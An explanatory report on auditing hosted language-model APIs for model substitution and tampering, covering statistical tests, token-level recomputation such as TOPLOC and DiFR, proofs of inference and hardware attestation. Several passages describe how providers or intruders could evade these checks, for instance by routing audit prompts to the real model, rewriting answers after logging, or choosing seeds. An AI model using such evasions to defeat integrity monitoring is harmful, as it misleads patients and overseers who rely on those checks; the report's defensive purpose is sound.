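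The test caught every swap of one model for another, except within Meta's Llama family. When Llama-3.1 8B replaced Llama-3.1 70B, the test detected the swap 75 percent of the time. A dishonest provider would want to make this kind of swap because the smaller model costs much less to run.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. The test flagged 11 of the services. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

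### Why honest providers differ

The audit showed that 11 services answered differently from Meta's weights, but it did not show that their operators had cheated. Providers make many choices that change a model's answers, and they rarely document those choices.

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits changes some of its answers. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by passing any service that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. An honest provider that discloses its 4-bit weights may give the same answers as a dishonest one that sells them as the full model.

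Sampling settings affect the output too. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Providers may also exclude the least likely tokens, penalise repetition or add a system prompt that customers can't see.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces an audit called IRIS that asks a model for random numbers or strings. Models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. When the researchers requested the same open model from different providers, IRIS could distinguish the providers in 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in number formats and GPU software.

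A trivial difference in output can look like a different model. On one service run by Hugging Face, the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged Mistral-7B in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the rest of the text by one character. After researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21 percent of trials.

An auditor can avoid such false alarms by tolerating more variation, but an intruder can then make larger changes without failing the test.

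### Ranking each answer

A dishonest provider may also try to pass the audit. *Model Equality Testing* sends the same prompt about ten times, which few ordinary customers do. A provider that noticed the pattern could send those requests to the real model and all others to a cheaper one.

According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 study by Cai and others found that providers could escape detection by compressing the model, using a substitute model for only a random share of answers, or treating benchmark questions differently. The study also found that asking a model for its name doesn't reveal its size, version or number format, and that a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing fails to notice compression.

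Zhu and colleagues designed their test to resemble normal use. It sends 100 prompts taken from real conversations and requests only one answer to each. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times on the auditor's machine, where the provider can't see it.

The test scores each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words fall. (The score is the average logarithm of those positions.) It then ranks the service's answer among the 100 local ones:

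r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An r of 0.95 means the words in the service's answer were less expected than those in about 95 of the 100 local answers.

If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce ranks that bunch together. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and measures how far they are from even spacing, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

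ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 are close to that and give an ω² of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. An honest service gets an ω² above roughly 0.46 about 5 percent of the time, so a service with the second set of ranks would fail at the 5 percent level.

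Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that swapped anywhere from none to all of their answers, and averaged their test's detection rate over that range. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was between 39 and 64 percent, compared with 21 to 63 percent for the earlier test. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was 5 percent, no better than the false alarm rate. The test detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules much more often, with averages of 86 to 90 percent.

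The last result matters most for tampering, because an intruder can add such a prompt without changing the weights. But these prompts change how the model responds overall. A prompt line that affected only questions about warfarin would leave most of the 100 answers unchanged.

### Counting surprising answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses honest variation directly. Its test also needs the model's weights, but it doesn't generate new reference answers for each prompt. The auditor sends about 200 requests, then uses a trusted copy of the model to calculate how surprising each returned answer is.

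The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. For every position t in an answer, the trusted copy supplies the actual surprisal sₜ, the average surprisal Hₜ it would expect from its own choices, and the variance σₜ² of those choices. The score for the whole answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

z is the difference between an answer's total surprisal and the total expected under the model, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the total normally varies by chance. If the expected total is 60, the standard deviation is 8, and the actual total is 90, then z is 30/8, or 3.75.

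Before counting unusual answers, the auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of a setting that makes every answer a little more or less surprising. Answers from a substitute model should still stand out. The test statistic is simply a count:

K = the number of answers with z above 3

The service fails the test if K exceeds a set threshold. The auditor sets the threshold by running the trusted copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, including different temperatures, penalties and number formats. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

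Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from commercial services for about 30 dollars. They measured false alarms on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and appeared honest based on their documentation and a short test. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9 percent. When they left penalties out of the honest configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9 percent of audits.

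To measure the test's statistical power, the researchers mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the claimed one. The table gives the chance of detecting a swap for Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 ordinary requests with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute model | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
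| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older release of the claimed model, served by two companies. The test usually caught one company's version at a 10 percent swap and almost never caught the other's, even with 400 requests. A customer can't know in advance which substitute they face, so passing the test does not rule out a model closely related to the promised one.

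In the same study, the two earlier tests never detected a 10 percent swap with 200 short requests. Mei and colleagues had adapted these tests and raised their thresholds to tolerate the same honest configurations. The result shows how much power a test can lose when it must accept every reasonable way of running a model, and it doesn't contradict the earlier results.

*API-TAIL*'s tolerance also let services using 4-bit weights pass when answers were short, so a customer who wants to detect compression needs a different test.

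### Swapping only some answers

Suppose a provider sends a random 10 percent of requests to another model. The chance that 200 test requests include none of the swapped answers is:

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007

The auditor will almost certainly receive some answers from the substitute model, and on average 20, but may not recognise them. If the threshold is 7 and no answer from the real model scores above 3, at least 8 of those 20 must score above 3 for the auditor to detect the substitution. A substitute that writes much like the real model may not produce that many.

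Now suppose the swap affects only one request in 100,000. The chance that 200 random requests include even one swapped answer is:

1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

The audit would have a 0.2 percent chance of including a swapped answer. To raise that to 95 percent, the auditor would need about 300,000 requests. These would cost between 10 and 230 dollars at the prices in *API-TAIL*, and scoring the answers would take 50 to 200 hours on a GPU. A hospital could afford that, but it would have no reliable way to pick out one swapped answer among 300,000.

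Zhang and colleagues calculated that halving the share of swapped answers doubles the number of requests needed to detect the swap if the substitute often gives answers that the real model almost never gives, and quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap heavily. In their tests with random strings on commercial models, IRIS needed about 64 requests to detect a 5 percent swap, 32 for 10 percent and 16 for 20 percent, which fits the doubling pattern. Extending those figures to one swapped answer in 100,000 gives about 320,000 requests under doubling and 1.6 billion under quadrupling.

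These calculations assume that the swap is random. If it happens only for certain accounts or subjects, extra requests from other accounts or on other subjects don't help detect it.

### Why intruders are harder to catch than dishonest providers

Most published tests are designed to catch providers who save money by serving a cheaper model. IRIS ignores changes to temperature or reasoning effort, on the grounds that a gateway gains nothing from them. Swapping one answer in 100,000 saves a provider almost nothing, so they have to swap a large share of answers to make the fraud worthwhile, and a few hundred requests can detect that. An intruder who wants to mislead one patient needs to change only one answer, which the same tests are unlikely to catch.

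Some intruders change everything, as happened at Prime Intellect. The original weights were public, so a customer could have run a trusted copy and compared its outputs with the API's using a two-sample test. This might have exposed the swap, since Gao and colleagues could often detect 42 steps of fine-tuning with such a test.

The most promising way to detect small edits to the weights is to test for any change at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time.

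An edit made with ROME can slightly shift the scores for related subjects, as it did for the sore shoulder in the toy example. On a tied prompt, even a small shift could change which answer the model gives. Chauvin and colleagues tested fine-tuning, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and random noise, but not ROME-style edits. Their method ranked a model changed by only a single step of fine-tuning as more suspicious than an unchanged one 87 percent of the time.

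Each check with this method takes 15 very short requests, and hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per service per year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public list of changes about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer one.

An alarm of this kind doesn't reveal the cause, since an update to the GPU software can also break a tie. The customer has to check whether the provider announced a change and, if not, ask the provider. Because the method compares a service with its own earlier answers, it can't detect an edit that an intruder made before monitoring began.

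To check for edits aimed at particular users, the hospital could use the scoring step from *API-TAIL* on the answers its patients actually received, because that step needs only the text, the full prompt and a trusted copy of the model. An intruder would have no test requests to recognise, and the check would cover every account.

But the score works poorly for a single altered answer. If z followed a normal distribution, about 135 of every 100,000 honest answers would score above 3, and some honest settings produce far more. The altered answer might not score above 3 at all. Suppose an intruder changes "not safe" to "safe" in the answer with a standard deviation of 8. If this adds 10 to the answer's surprisal, it raises z by only 1.25. If the edit is in the weights, the false word may have very high surprisal under the trusted copy, but the rest of the answer will still look normal.

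An intruder who knows about the audit has more ways to evade it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against an intruder who understands it and reroutes only the prompts likely to give unusual scores. Requests for random numbers, which IRIS uses, would be easy to spot in a hospital chatbot's traffic. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that a weaker model can learn to imitate the answers an identity test looks for.

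A test that compares answers token by token, using a shared random seed or the model's internal activations, can detect smaller changes but generally needs the provider's help.

### Closed models

Customers of closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude can't run the weights themselves, so they can't use the tests by Zhu and Mei and their colleagues. But they can collect reference answers from the developer's official service and compare a reseller's answers with them.

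In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three resellers that offered unofficial access to well-known models. They checked eight models from each, including some open ones, with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Of the 24 services, 11 appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

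The researchers also checked their tools on six services they had built themselves, three that served the promised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services in 3 percent of trials and missed a substitute in 5 percent. The test from *Model Equality Testing* had a similar false alarm rate, 4.67 percent, but missed a substitute in 18.67 percent.

A service can pass a fingerprint test and still answer poorly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in the fingerprint test, but they scored about 37 percent on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. The study doesn't establish why. A hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed this, so it should also test the service on the subjects its patients ask about.

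The official service is a useful reference only if no one has tampered with it. If someone changes the weights on the developer's own servers, a reseller who honestly forwards requests will return the same tampered answers as the official service, so comparing the two will not reveal the change.

Customers can sometimes compare the outputs of two clouds that host the same closed model. Anthropic's routing fault affected a much larger share of requests on its own platform than on Amazon's, so a comparison made when the fault was at its worst might have revealed it. But the outputs may also differ for harmless reasons, so the customer needs to know how much they normally differ.

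The remaining option is to compare the service's current output with its past output. Chauvin and colleagues' method does this without needing the weights, and the test from *Model Equality Testing* can also compare this month's answers with last month's. Both require the customer to save reference answers before anything goes wrong and replace them after each announced update.

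## Recomputing a sample of answers on a trusted machine

Someone who has the real weights and a record of a service's answers can recompute some of those answers on a separate machine that the intruder doesn't control and check whether the results match. A provider can do this for its own closed model, and the hospital can do it for an open one.

Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every request and answer with the settings used. An isolated verification server would rerun a random sample with a trusted copy of the model, and staff would investigate large differences. The comparison is complicated because two untampered runs often give different results.

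### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 format can store only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore gives two answers:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first sum, the computer has to round 257 to 256 twice. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but a large model needs billions of additions per token.

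The order depends on the type of chip and on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPUs split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A patient's question can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the chatbot. The model usually still picks the same token, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

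Engineers can remove much of this variation. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab released GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. They produced 1,000 identical runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Later methods lose less speed. *EigenAI* (2026) reports fixed-order matrix multiplication at 95 to 98 percent of normal speed on one generation of NVIDIA chips. *LLM-42* applies the fixed order only to requests that need it. It generates tokens normally, checks them, and goes back if the check gives different tokens.

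The verifier's hardware may also differ from the provider's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that keeps arithmetic operations in the same order on different GPUs and for batches of 1 to 64. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites Hawkeye, a system that reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. But *Vosti* (2026) points out that reproducing the arithmetic is not enough, because the inference server's scheduler and cache determine what the GPU receives.

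If a service were fully reproducible, the verifier could treat any difference as a fault. Karvonen and colleagues expect many providers to keep using a mixture of chips and software, so verifiers will still need rules that allow for differences not caused by tampering.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the model's working

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing each token. Most of the team worked at Prime Intellect, which later found a substitute model behind its DeepSeek service.

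For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer produces 4,096 activations per token. Once every 32 tokens, the server keeps the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through these values at their positions and stores the coefficients, so it doesn't need to store the positions separately. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262 kilobytes for all the activations.

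The verifier runs the trusted model on the prompt and the finished answer together in one prefill pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again token by token. The verifier then finds the 128 largest activations from this pass and compares them with the values the polynomial gives at those positions.

Each value has an exponent and a fraction, like the weights in the bit-flip example. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the fractions (which range from 0 to 127) have a mean difference above 10 or a median difference above 8.

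| What differed between the two runs | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software | At most 28 |
| A short hidden prompt to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden prompt to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| A hidden prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| The model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues' method produced no false alarms and no misses in these tests. It also caught a 16-bit model presented as a 32-bit one, but the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions was small. For a Llama model with 13 billion weights, fingerprinting took 0.26 milliseconds per token and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers while training a model, where checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

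Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt or to the weights are much harder to detect. They did not test narrow edits like the one that reversed the advice on chest pain, or models modified to stop refusing requests, so it is unclear whether TOPLOC would have detected Prime Intellect's substitute.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations belong together, not that the model chose the text. An intruder could get around it by changing "not safe" to "safe", running the real model over the altered answer and storing a valid fingerprint of it.

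### DiFR: checking each choice of token

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the server's choice of each token. The inference server vLLM gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number called a seed determines all of these random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate them.

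Suppose the hospital's chatbot is describing ibuprofen with warfarin. The trusted copy produces these totals, using invented numbers and a temperature of 1. (At other temperatures, the server multiplies the random number by the temperature.)

| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| risky | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| safe | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

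The trusted copy picks "dangerous". The verifier subtracts the logged word's total from the total of the word the trusted copy picked. The gap is 0 if the log also has "dangerous", and 5.3 − 1.4 = 3.9 if it has "safe". Different hardware might change a score by a few hundredths, but that can change which word is picked only when two totals are almost tied, and the gap is then tiny.

In most honest configurations tested, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest machines.

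The provider stores only the text, the settings and the seed, and does no extra computing. The verifier needs one prefill pass, which processes tokens three to five times as fast as normal generation.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the changed service scores worse than one from the unchanged service, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

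| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 52.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 62.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.9% |

When the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

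A single altered word is harder to judge than these changes, which affected the whole service. On untampered machines running Llama-3.1-8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9, and about four in 10,000 were tokens that the verifier's settings excluded. A gap of 3.9 would therefore be unusual, but a busy service would produce some every day without any tampering. An answer altered so that it wrongly told a patient with chest pain to stay at home would probably contain several large gaps close together, which should happen much less often by chance.

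Customers can run a simpler version of this check without the provider's help if the model is open. They set the temperature to zero, so the server adds no random numbers and no seed is needed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq and Silicon Flow gave results consistent with the number formats they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest service could pass the check by using the real model only at temperature zero.

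A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens and needs 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, but an intruder can get around it in the same way.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a detection rate of 96.02 percent for a newer fingerprint, compared with 82.59 percent for TOPLOC in the same tests. TOPLOC's perfect score in its developers' tests therefore depended on which changes they tried. The newer method adds about 1 percent to the provider's computing time, but it can still miss a change within its tolerance or in a layer that the verifier doesn't select.

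### Proofs that need no rerun

A customer who can't get the weights can't rerun the model, but can check a cryptographic proof of inference instead. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a checksum does, and later supplies a proof that those weights produced a particular answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing about the weights from it.

These proofs used to be far too slow for a chatbot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for one proof of a 7-billion-weight Llama model with the 2024 system zkLLM. In January 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days, assuming every token needed its own proof.

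Newer systems prove many tokens together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 6.4 cents. Proving tokens with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The 4,096-token proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs of this size would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

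Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It handles a Llama 4 model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. On one H100 GPU, it proves about 111 tokens per second, and the proof for each request is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, the proof covers only one token of the answer. FlashProve also accepts an answer that somebody has cut short, which could be dangerous if the missing words were "but only if your doctor agrees".

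Both systems require whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model. Solberg's converted Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same token first at 86.3 percent of positions. The loss of quality may be small, since converted versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad knowledge test. But the provider has to answer patients with the converted model, because a proof of the converted model's output doesn't cover answers generated by the original.

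Proving only part of the calculation saves time but can miss tampering. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. The five always included the first and last chunks, and the verifier chose the other three at random. If one of the remaining 161 chunks was false, the verifier had a 3 in 161 chance of choosing it, or about 1.9 percent.

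A provider checking its own servers needs much less computation to rerun answers than to prove they were computed correctly. Proofs are more useful to a customer who doesn't trust the provider and can't get the weights.

### How much traffic to recheck

Suppose an intruder alters a fraction f of answers at random, and the verifier reruns a fraction s of all traffic. The chance that a given answer is both altered and rechecked is f × s. Over N answers, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is:

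1 − (1 − fs)^N

If the hospital's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, the monthly chances are:

| Share of answers altered | 1% rechecked | 10% rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

If the intruder alters exactly one answer, the chance of rechecking it is s, no matter how many other answers the chatbot gives. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also audits only a sample of requests, but it targets providers that cheat often to save money.

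The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every altered answer it reruns. If it recognises only half, the 63 percent falls to 39 percent. Staff may also want to see several suspicious answers before they act. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of messages are altered, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered message, but 12,460 checks are needed for the same chance of including at least 100.

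Rechecking every answer may be practical because prefill is three to five times as fast as generation. For short prompts, it might add between a fifth and a third to the GPU time. The hospital could instead recheck every answer about medicines or urgent symptoms and 1 percent of the rest. It could also hold back those answers until they pass, so that the patient never sees an altered one.

Any random selection of what to check has to happen after the record is final. Lim and Yong warn that if the selection depends only on data from the server, a dishonest server can keep changing that data until the selection misses the altered part. With GPT-2, a small, older model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a method that prevents a similar trick by making the provider commit to a 224-byte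 fingerprint before it learns what the verifier will check.

### Where the recorder must sit

A rerun can only test the answer in the log, which may not be the one the patient read. If the compromised host writes the log, the intruder can record the model's real answer, which will pass the test, and send the patient a false one.

The table shows which changes a rerun could reveal if the intruder doesn't control the recorder and the change is large enough to detect.

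| Where the recorder sits | Edited weights | Answer rewritten on the host | Answer rewritten by a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the inference server, before the answer leaves it | Yes | Only if the rewriting happens before recording | No |
| Provider's API server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital's own software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rinberg and colleagues put the recorder on the API server, a separate machine that every incoming and outgoing message must pass through. As with the host's other logs, nobody should be able to change old entries. Recording in the hospital's own software also covers any gateways, but the hospital needs the seed and settings for each answer and has to protect the log, which contains patients' medical questions.

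The verification server should load the model from a separately stored copy with a verified signature. If it uses the same storage as the inference server, a replaced file will produce the same false answers on both machines. It should also use the approved system prompt rather than the one in the log. A rerun of Grok's replies from May 2025 using the logged prompt would have included the unauthorised instruction and reproduced the same replies.

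The intruder must not be able to choose the seed either. If the real model gives "safe" a 2 percent chance, an intruder who can try different seeds will get that word after about 50 attempts on average. The trusted copy will then also pick "safe", and the gap will be zero. The API server or the customer should therefore generate the seed, and the server should not be able to discard an answer and try again without leaving a record.

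Even with a trustworthy recorder, an intruder can make changes too small to distinguish from rounding. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that rerunning models in bfloat16 produced errors large enough for attackers to exploit. Token-DiFR leaves less room for such changes. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of tokens were close enough to a tie for rounding to change the choice, usually between two options. An intruder could switch those tokens without raising an alarm, but could turn "dangerous" into "safe" only where the two words' scores were almost tied after the random numbers were added.

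## Hardware attestation of inference, and attacks on it

Attestation lets the hospital check the server before sending a patient's question, whereas recomputing an answer can reveal tampering only after the server has produced it. The check depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protected hardware that the AEGIS gateway runs in.

The main TEEs in cloud servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine, and Intel's SGX, which protects a single program. The processor encrypts the protected memory and blocks the rest of the host, including the hypervisor, from using it. The hypervisor is the program a cloud provider uses to run customers' virtual machines and keep them apart.

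### From a measurement to an encrypted connection

When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its initial contents, called a measurement. The startup software can then extend this record by hashing each further component before running it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

A toy version doubles the old value and adds the component's checksum. Suppose the operating system has a checksum of 5, the inference server 3, and the model file 43, as in the earlier toy example:

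2×0 + 5 = 5

2×5 + 3 = 13

2×13 + 43 = 69

If somebody changes the model so that its checksum is 45, the final value is 71. Real systems use a much stronger hash function.

The hospital's software sends the server a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. Inside the TEE, the server creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key. It signs with a key that only genuine hardware should hold and that the manufacturer has certified.

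The hospital's software checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the approved value, 69. If everything matches, it encrypts the patient's question with the server's public key. Only the software described in the report can then decrypt the question.

If the report did not include the public key, an intruder could get a genuine report from a clean server, pass it on to the hospital, and receive the question on a different machine.

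A model's publisher can use the same check to protect the weights by encrypting the model file and releasing the decryption key only to a machine with an approved measurement. A cloud administrator who copies the file from storage can't read it. If the encryption also detects changes, the server will reject a replacement file.

The hospital still has to find out which measurement to approve. A provider that supplies both the server and the expected measurement could supply the measurement of a tampered version.

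### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's solution to this problem is a public log of software versions. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. For example, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac proofreads text by itself but uses PCC to summarise an email.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents its system mainly as a way to protect privacy, but many of the system's features also prevent tampering. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and can't load new code while running. The same integrity protection covers the model's files. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and run commands.

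Apple adds the measurement of every Private Cloud Compute release to an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that each node's attested measurement matches a release in the log. The device encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it, and the load balancers and other machines along the way cannot.

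The log can't stop Apple from releasing harmful software, but it makes doing so secretly much harder. If someone with Apple's signing key made a version to mislead one user, that user's device wouldn't use it unless it was in the log, where everyone could see the entry. But Apple only promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful one could run for weeks before outside researchers could examine it.

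PCC also makes it hard to target a particular person. An independent relay hides the device's network address, and the load balancer chooses nodes without identifying the user. If an intruder controlled one node in a thousand, a user's request would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a compromised node. But Dittmar and colleagues found that a node can use data in the access tokens to link requests from the same device, so an intruder who controlled a node could recognise a returning user, though not by name.

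Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes free tools for inspecting the log, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Dittmar and colleagues analysed the software on users' devices and confirmed that it follows the published protocol.

Dittmar and colleagues also point out that PCC has no reproducible builds, so outsiders can't compile the source code and get exactly the program Apple runs. Apple publishes only part of the source anyway, so researchers have to analyse the compiled programs, which is much slower. In the published code, a node checks the signature on a user's access token. When the team replaced that signature with zeros, the live service still accepted the token. This affects who can use PCC, not what it answers, but someone who had only read the source code would have thought the check was active.

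### The move to Google Cloud

Until 2026, PCC ran only in Apple's own data centres. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new features would run on Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple is also keeping its own servers running.

Apple no longer makes all the hardware or controls the buildings that house it, so it added protections. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a forged report from one shouldn't be enough to pass. The keys that decrypt requests sit in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

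Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the host software, which runs outside the protected virtual machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple phased in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so early users may not have had all of them.

Apple relies partly on auditors for the hardware in its original system. The accounting firm Ernst & Young was involved in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a public report on the company's controls that covers how Apple set up PCC between May 2025 and April 2026. Such an audit can examine how staff handle machines, which attestation can't measure.

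### Confidential GPUs

A TEE on the main processor alone doesn't protect a large model, because the weights and the KV cache are in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU signs its own attestation report, which the protected virtual machine checks before sending the GPU any data. The first such GPU, the H100, dates from 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

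The H100 encrypts data sent between it and the main processor. It doesn't encrypt its own memory, but hardware rules deny the host and other devices access to the protected part. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, so attaching a probe to them is much harder than attaching one to a removable memory module. The access rules wouldn't stop Rowhammer, although researchers have not yet used it to flip bits on GPUs with the H100's type of memory.

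Encryption slows data transfers to and from the GPU but not the calculations inside it. In 2024, Phala, which sells confidential computing services, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical language-model requests on the H100, and almost none for large models and long prompts. Loading a model can take much longer. If encryption reduced the transfer speed from 50 to 4 gigabytes per second, loading 140 gigabytes would take 35 seconds instead of 2.8. A server that loads the model once and runs for weeks would hardly be affected.

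### Who offers attested inference

A hospital that wants attested inference can rent the hardware and build the service itself. Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and AWS all promote confidential computing for AI, and Google has offered protected H100 machines for its Kubernetes service since 2025. InfoQ reports that Google is also previewing cheaper machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, and that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's own.

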